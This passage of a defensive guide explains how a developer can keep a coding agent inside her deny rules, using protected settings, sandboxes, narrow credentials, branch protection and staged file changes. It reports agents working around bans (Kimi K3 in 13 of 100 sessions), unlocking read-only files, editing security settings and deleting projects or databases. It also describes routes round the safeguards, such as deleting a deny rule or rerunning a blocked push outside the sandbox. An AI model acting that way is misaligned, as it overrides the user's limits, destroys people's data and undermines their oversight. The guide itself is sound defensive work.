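None of the five studies measured what happens after a coding harness refuses a command because of a user's deny rule. Their results suggest workarounds should be uncommon if the agent knows what the ban protects and has an acceptable way to finish the task. Kimi K3's 13 violations in 100 sessions show that workarounds can still happen.

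### How an agent could tell what is forbidden

An agent needs to know more than which command the harness refused. The most useful fact is the outcome that the user wants to prevent, because the agent can compare any alternative with it. It also helps to know that the barrier is deliberate, which routes remain open and who can lift the ban. The developer could put this in CLAUDE.md:

> No commit may leave this machine by any route until I have reviewed it myself. You may download from the server and compare branches. If a step is blocked and you can't tell whether another method is allowed, leave it undone and list it in your final report.

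With this text, the agent can see that comparing branches is allowed and that publishing through another service isn't. The last sentence covers cases the developer didn't foresee and gives the agent a way to finish without guessing.

If she objected only to the method, she would write different instructions. For example, if pushes from her laptop fail an automated check and her team publishes through a release service instead, she could deny `git push` and tell the agent to use that service. The deny rule would be the same as before, but calling the release service would now follow her instructions rather than break the ban.

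## Who can change the rules, and limits outside the harness

In Lim and Neo's tests, most agents that encountered a read-only file tried to unlock it or get around the lock. The developer's deny rule is also stored in a file, and her agent's job is to edit files. The fourth condition for a hard prohibition is therefore that neither the agent nor the project it works on can change the rule.

### Protected settings files

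The developer can keep her rules in three files: `~/.claude/settings.json`, which covers all her projects, and `.claude/settings.json` and `.claude/settings.local.json` inside the project. When she answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` for later sessions in that repository. The agent runs under her account, so the operating system lets it write to all three files.

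Claude Code guards them by treating `.claude` directories as protected paths, along with `.git`, the shell's startup files and some other configuration. Anthropic documented the following outcomes on 23 September 2026.

| Mode | What Claude Code does when the agent tries to write to a protected path |
|---|---|
| Manual, `acceptEdits` | Asks a person |
| `plan` | Allows the write if the user made `bypassPermissions` available at launch; otherwise the reviewing model or a person decides |
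| `auto` | Sends the write to the reviewing model |
| `dontAsk` | Refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Allows the write |

In `bypassPermissions` mode, the agent can open the settings file with its ordinary editing tool and delete the rule against pushing. The rule applies in that mode as long as it exists, so it meets the third condition, but by default it fails the fourth. In Manual and auto modes, a person or model reviews the edit, so keeping the rule in place depends on that reviewer's judgment.

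An allow rule such as `Edit(.claude/**)` doesn't skip these checks, but a developer's answer to a prompt can. As of 24 November, Anthropic says the prompt for a write to the project's `.claude` folder can include an option to allow all edits in that folder for the session. A developer who accepts so that the agent can update a saved command may also be letting it edit her deny list.

Agents sometimes change security settings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. It cites three in which write access to a project let an agent change the editor's security settings. In another report, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

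The developer can protect the file that holds her rule with another deny rule. If her project is in `~/shop`, she can add these two entries to her user settings:

- `Edit(~/.claude/settings.json)`
- `Edit(~/shop/.claude/settings*.json)`

Claude Code checks deny rules in every mode, so the first entry also stops the editing tools from changing the entry itself. A simpler option is `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which makes the file tools refuse writes to settings files in every mode, even inside the project. Since version 2.1.248, she can also start a session with `--restricted`, which prevents Claude Code from entering `bypassPermissions` mode and, in auto mode, stops the reviewing model from approving writes to protected paths.

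None of these options reliably stops a script that opens the settings file directly. Turning on the sandbox helps because Claude Code adds the paths in her `Edit` deny rules to the sandbox's limits, and the operating system enforces those limits on scripts as well.

A hook is easier to tamper with than a deny rule. If the developer keeps the script for her refusal message in an ordinary project folder, an agent in `acceptEdits` or auto mode can rewrite it without a prompt or review. A downloaded project may also be able to turn the hook off by setting `disableAllHooks` to `true`, because Anthropic says that project settings take precedence over user settings for that option. This wouldn't cancel her deny rule, which is another reason to keep the rule alongside the hook.

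Fei, Fei and colleagues found in *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) that deny rules in some tools may not remain in effect after changes made through replies to permission prompts.

### Helper agents and tool servers

An agent can delegate work to helper agents, which Anthropic calls subagents. Anthropic says that in auto mode, Claude Code checks each of a helper's actions in the same order and against the same rules as the main agent's, and ignores any permission mode in the helper's definition. Whether helpers inherit the rules in the same way in other modes is unconfirmed, so the developer should test this by having a helper attempt a push from a disposable repository. She can also block one kind of helper with a rule such as `Agent(Explore)`, or all helpers with `Agent`.

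A different agent program started from the shell is unlikely to follow her rules, because its calls go through its own harness and Claude Code can check only the command that starts it. In auto mode, the reviewing model blocks by default the launch of an agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox. It also blocks attempts by the agent to operate Claude Code's interface by sending keystrokes to its terminal. In `bypassPermissions` mode, only a hook or a matching deny or ask rule would stop either action.

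Claude Code checks the agent's call to an external tool server against the deny rules, but it doesn't check what the server then does. The developer's rule `Bash(git push *)` doesn't match a call to a server tool that writes files to the shared repository. To block that call, she needs a separate rule that names the tool or denies the whole server.

Blocking only some uses of a server's tool is harder. When Claude Code loads a settings file, it skips any rule for such a tool that has a pattern in parentheses. Interactive sessions list the skipped rules in a dialog at startup, and `claude doctor` also lists them, but someone who only starts scripted runs could easily miss this and believe that the rules work. The user has to pass such a rule on the command line with `--disallowedTools`.

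The built-in sandbox doesn't cover tool servers either, because it applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* (as of May 2026) shows how to start a server inside the same sandbox software, which limits what the server can do on the user's machine.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox can stop commands that a deny rule's pattern misses. Once a command is running, the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or reach the network, no matter how the agent wrote the command.

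Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes Claude Code's default limits as of 2 June 2026. Sandboxed commands can write only in the working directory but can read almost the whole computer, including the folders that usually hold login keys. They can't reach any website or server until someone approves its domain. Anthropic says effective sandboxing needs both file and network limits. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the keys it can read, and one that could change any file could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

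With the default settings, a command can still run outside the sandbox. For example, the agent might write a push in a form that the developer's deny rule misses but her allow rule `Bash(git *)` matches.

1. Claude Code runs the command in the sandbox, which blocks the connection because nobody has approved the server's domain.
2. The agent sees the failure and asks to run the same command outside the sandbox.
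3. The request goes through the usual permission checks. As of 24 November, an allow rule or `bypassPermissions` mode can approve it without a prompt.
4. The push runs outside the sandbox, and the commits reach the shared server.

Strict sandbox mode prevents this. The developer turns it on by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, and Claude Code then ignores requests to leave the sandbox. Commands listed under `excludedCommands` still run outside it, so she should keep git and any command that can start git off that list. She should also set `failIfUnavailable` to `true`. Otherwise, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed, and nobody would notice overnight.

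Such fallbacks are common. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six harnesses, Codex and Cursor turned on a sandbox by default but could rerun a failed command outside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code left the sandbox off unless the user turned it on, and OpenCode had no sandbox. Codex's prompt for leaving the sandbox showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files, so a person answering the prompt has little more information than a deny rule uses.

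Even in strict mode, a sandbox leaves several gaps. It doesn't prevent damage inside its limits, so a command can still delete the working directory. The network filter works by domain, so it can't permit downloads from the code server while blocking pushes to the same address. It also relies on the domain name a program supplies, which a hostile program may be able to falsify. Claude Code's file tools don't run in the sandbox, so they depend on permission rules. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended runs, and that users can place it inside a container or virtual machine, which also confines the file tools.

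Sandboxes can also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found sandboxes that were too strict or too permissive in 41 of their 290 reports, including some that stopped test suites or builds from running. They say repeated prompts to leave the sandbox push users to turn it off, which also removes its protection against calls that deny rules miss.

### Credentials with narrow rights

A credential, such as a password or access token, determines what the remote service lets the agent do. If the only git credential the agent can use is read-only, the agent can still download code, but the server rejects every push, whether it comes from a command, a script or a helper agent. A network filter can't distinguish downloads from pushes in this way, and a read-only credential is probably the most effective limit for the developer's overnight run.

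Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a way to allow some pushes without giving the agent broad access. A check outside the agent confirms that a push goes only to the configured branch, then attaches the access token and sends the request to GitHub. Like the gate in Dhuri's experiment, it works no matter how the agent writes the command.

A narrow credential doesn't protect local files, and it doesn't help if the agent can find a broader credential, such as the colleague's login in Lim and Neo's tests. The sandbox's default read access makes broader credentials easier to find, so the developer should add the folders that hold her other credentials to `denyRead`, a list of paths that sandboxed commands can't read. To block the agent's file tools too, she needs a `Read` deny rule or a container.

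### Checks on the remote service

The remote service can also refuse an action that the credential would otherwise permit. With branch protection, for example, the repository's owner can require that changes to the main branch go through a reviewed pull request, and the server then rejects direct pushes to it. Anthropic notes that branch protection still applies to pushes that auto mode permits.

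Branch protection covers pushes that the deny rule misses, and the agent can't lift it by editing a file on the developer's machine. But it typically protects only particular branches, so an agent could still push to a new branch and put commits on the shared server before the developer had reviewed them. Branch protection is enough for a team that wants to keep unreviewed code out of its product, but not for a developer who wants no commits to leave her machine.

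For irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, the service can require a person to confirm, or delay the deletion so that the owner can cancel it. The confirmation should go through a channel the agent can't use. If the agent's own credential is enough to confirm the action, the agent can do so itself with one more call.

### Staged file changes

Network limits and narrow credentials don't stop an agent from deleting local files it has permission to change. YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, adds a layer between the agent's commands and the computer's files. It lets the agent make changes but holds those changes back from the real files.

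1. When a command creates, changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original untouched. The agent sees its own changes as if they were real.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists for the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the agent finds an unwanted change, it can return to an earlier snapshot.
4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies or discards them. The agent can't do either.

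YoloFS also has rules for paths, because reading a secret can't be undone. A rule can deny access to a path, allow only reading, or ask the user, and it applies whichever command tries to reach the path. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access, so an overnight run doesn't hang. The rules meet the fourth condition because the part of YoloFS that runs in the operating system's kernel rejects any attempt by the agent's processes to change a rule, approve a request or apply staged changes.

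Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a command that was supposed to check the code for errors also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes.

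In the other three tasks, the agent considered the changes normal. One deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original, and the agent noted the deletion but accepted it. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a user could have rejected them, but the study didn't test whether users would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a person reviewing hundreds of changes from an overnight run could easily miss an unwanted one.

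On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task. Without YoloFS, it succeeded 98% of the time and needed 0.9 answers. Each task was a single operation and the test program approved every request, so the results show only that staging didn't hinder simple work.

Git provides some of the same protection, but it doesn't record files the user has told it to ignore, and the agent can delete the folder where Git stores its history. Zhong and colleagues found at least partly permanent damage in 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome they could determine.

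YoloFS covers only files. If the developer's agent commits its fix and pushes it, the commit reaches the shared server immediately, while YoloFS is still holding the local copy for her review. Staging helps against deletions and bad edits, but she needs a different limit for the push.

### Two deletions as tests

Reports in April 2026 described an AI agent deleting a database belonging to the company PocketOS. In September 2026, a developer reported that a script written by an agent had deleted 48,000 files. The second account is based on a post that is no longer online, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. The answers below are inferences from how each limit works, not findings from an investigation of either case.

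Whether a deny rule could have prevented the deletion of the PocketOS database depends on how the agent sent the request. If the agent used a command or server tool made for managing databases, a rule that named the deletion could have matched. If it sent a web request from the shell, a rule for the database tool would not have applied. The company would have needed to block the program that sent the request, which agents also use for harmless work, and a script could have bypassed that rule too.

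A rule against the usual deletion command would probably not have matched in the case of the 48,000 files, because the deletion happened inside the script. Claude Code's built-in check on deletions of critical directories would probably have missed it too. A rule against running scripts could have matched, but few developers could work with an agent under that rule.

| Outside limit | PocketOS database | The 48,000 files |
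|---|---|---|
| Sandbox limits on files | No, if the database was on a remote service | Yes for files outside the folders the agent could write to, no for files inside them |
| Sandbox limits on the network | Yes, if the service's domain wasn't on the approved list | No |
| Credential without the right to delete | Yes, if the agent had no access to a broader one | No |
| Confirmation by a person on the remote service | Yes, if the agent couldn't confirm the deletion itself | No |
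| Staged file changes | No, if the database was on a remote service | Yes, unless the user applied the deletions after review |

No single limit in the table would have stopped both deletions in every case. A narrowly scoped credential or a confirmation step could have protected PocketOS most reliably, because the service enforces both no matter which program sends the request. A backup that the agent's credentials couldn't reach would have limited the loss, though it wouldn't have prevented the deletion.

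Whether the sandbox could have protected the 48,000 files depends on where they were. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved harm outside the project. A sandbox with default settings could often have prevented that harm if it was a write or a deletion. In the rest, the harm stayed inside the project, where such a sandbox permits changes. Staging would have covered both locations, and even a tired reviewer would have been unlikely to miss a list of 48,000 deletions.
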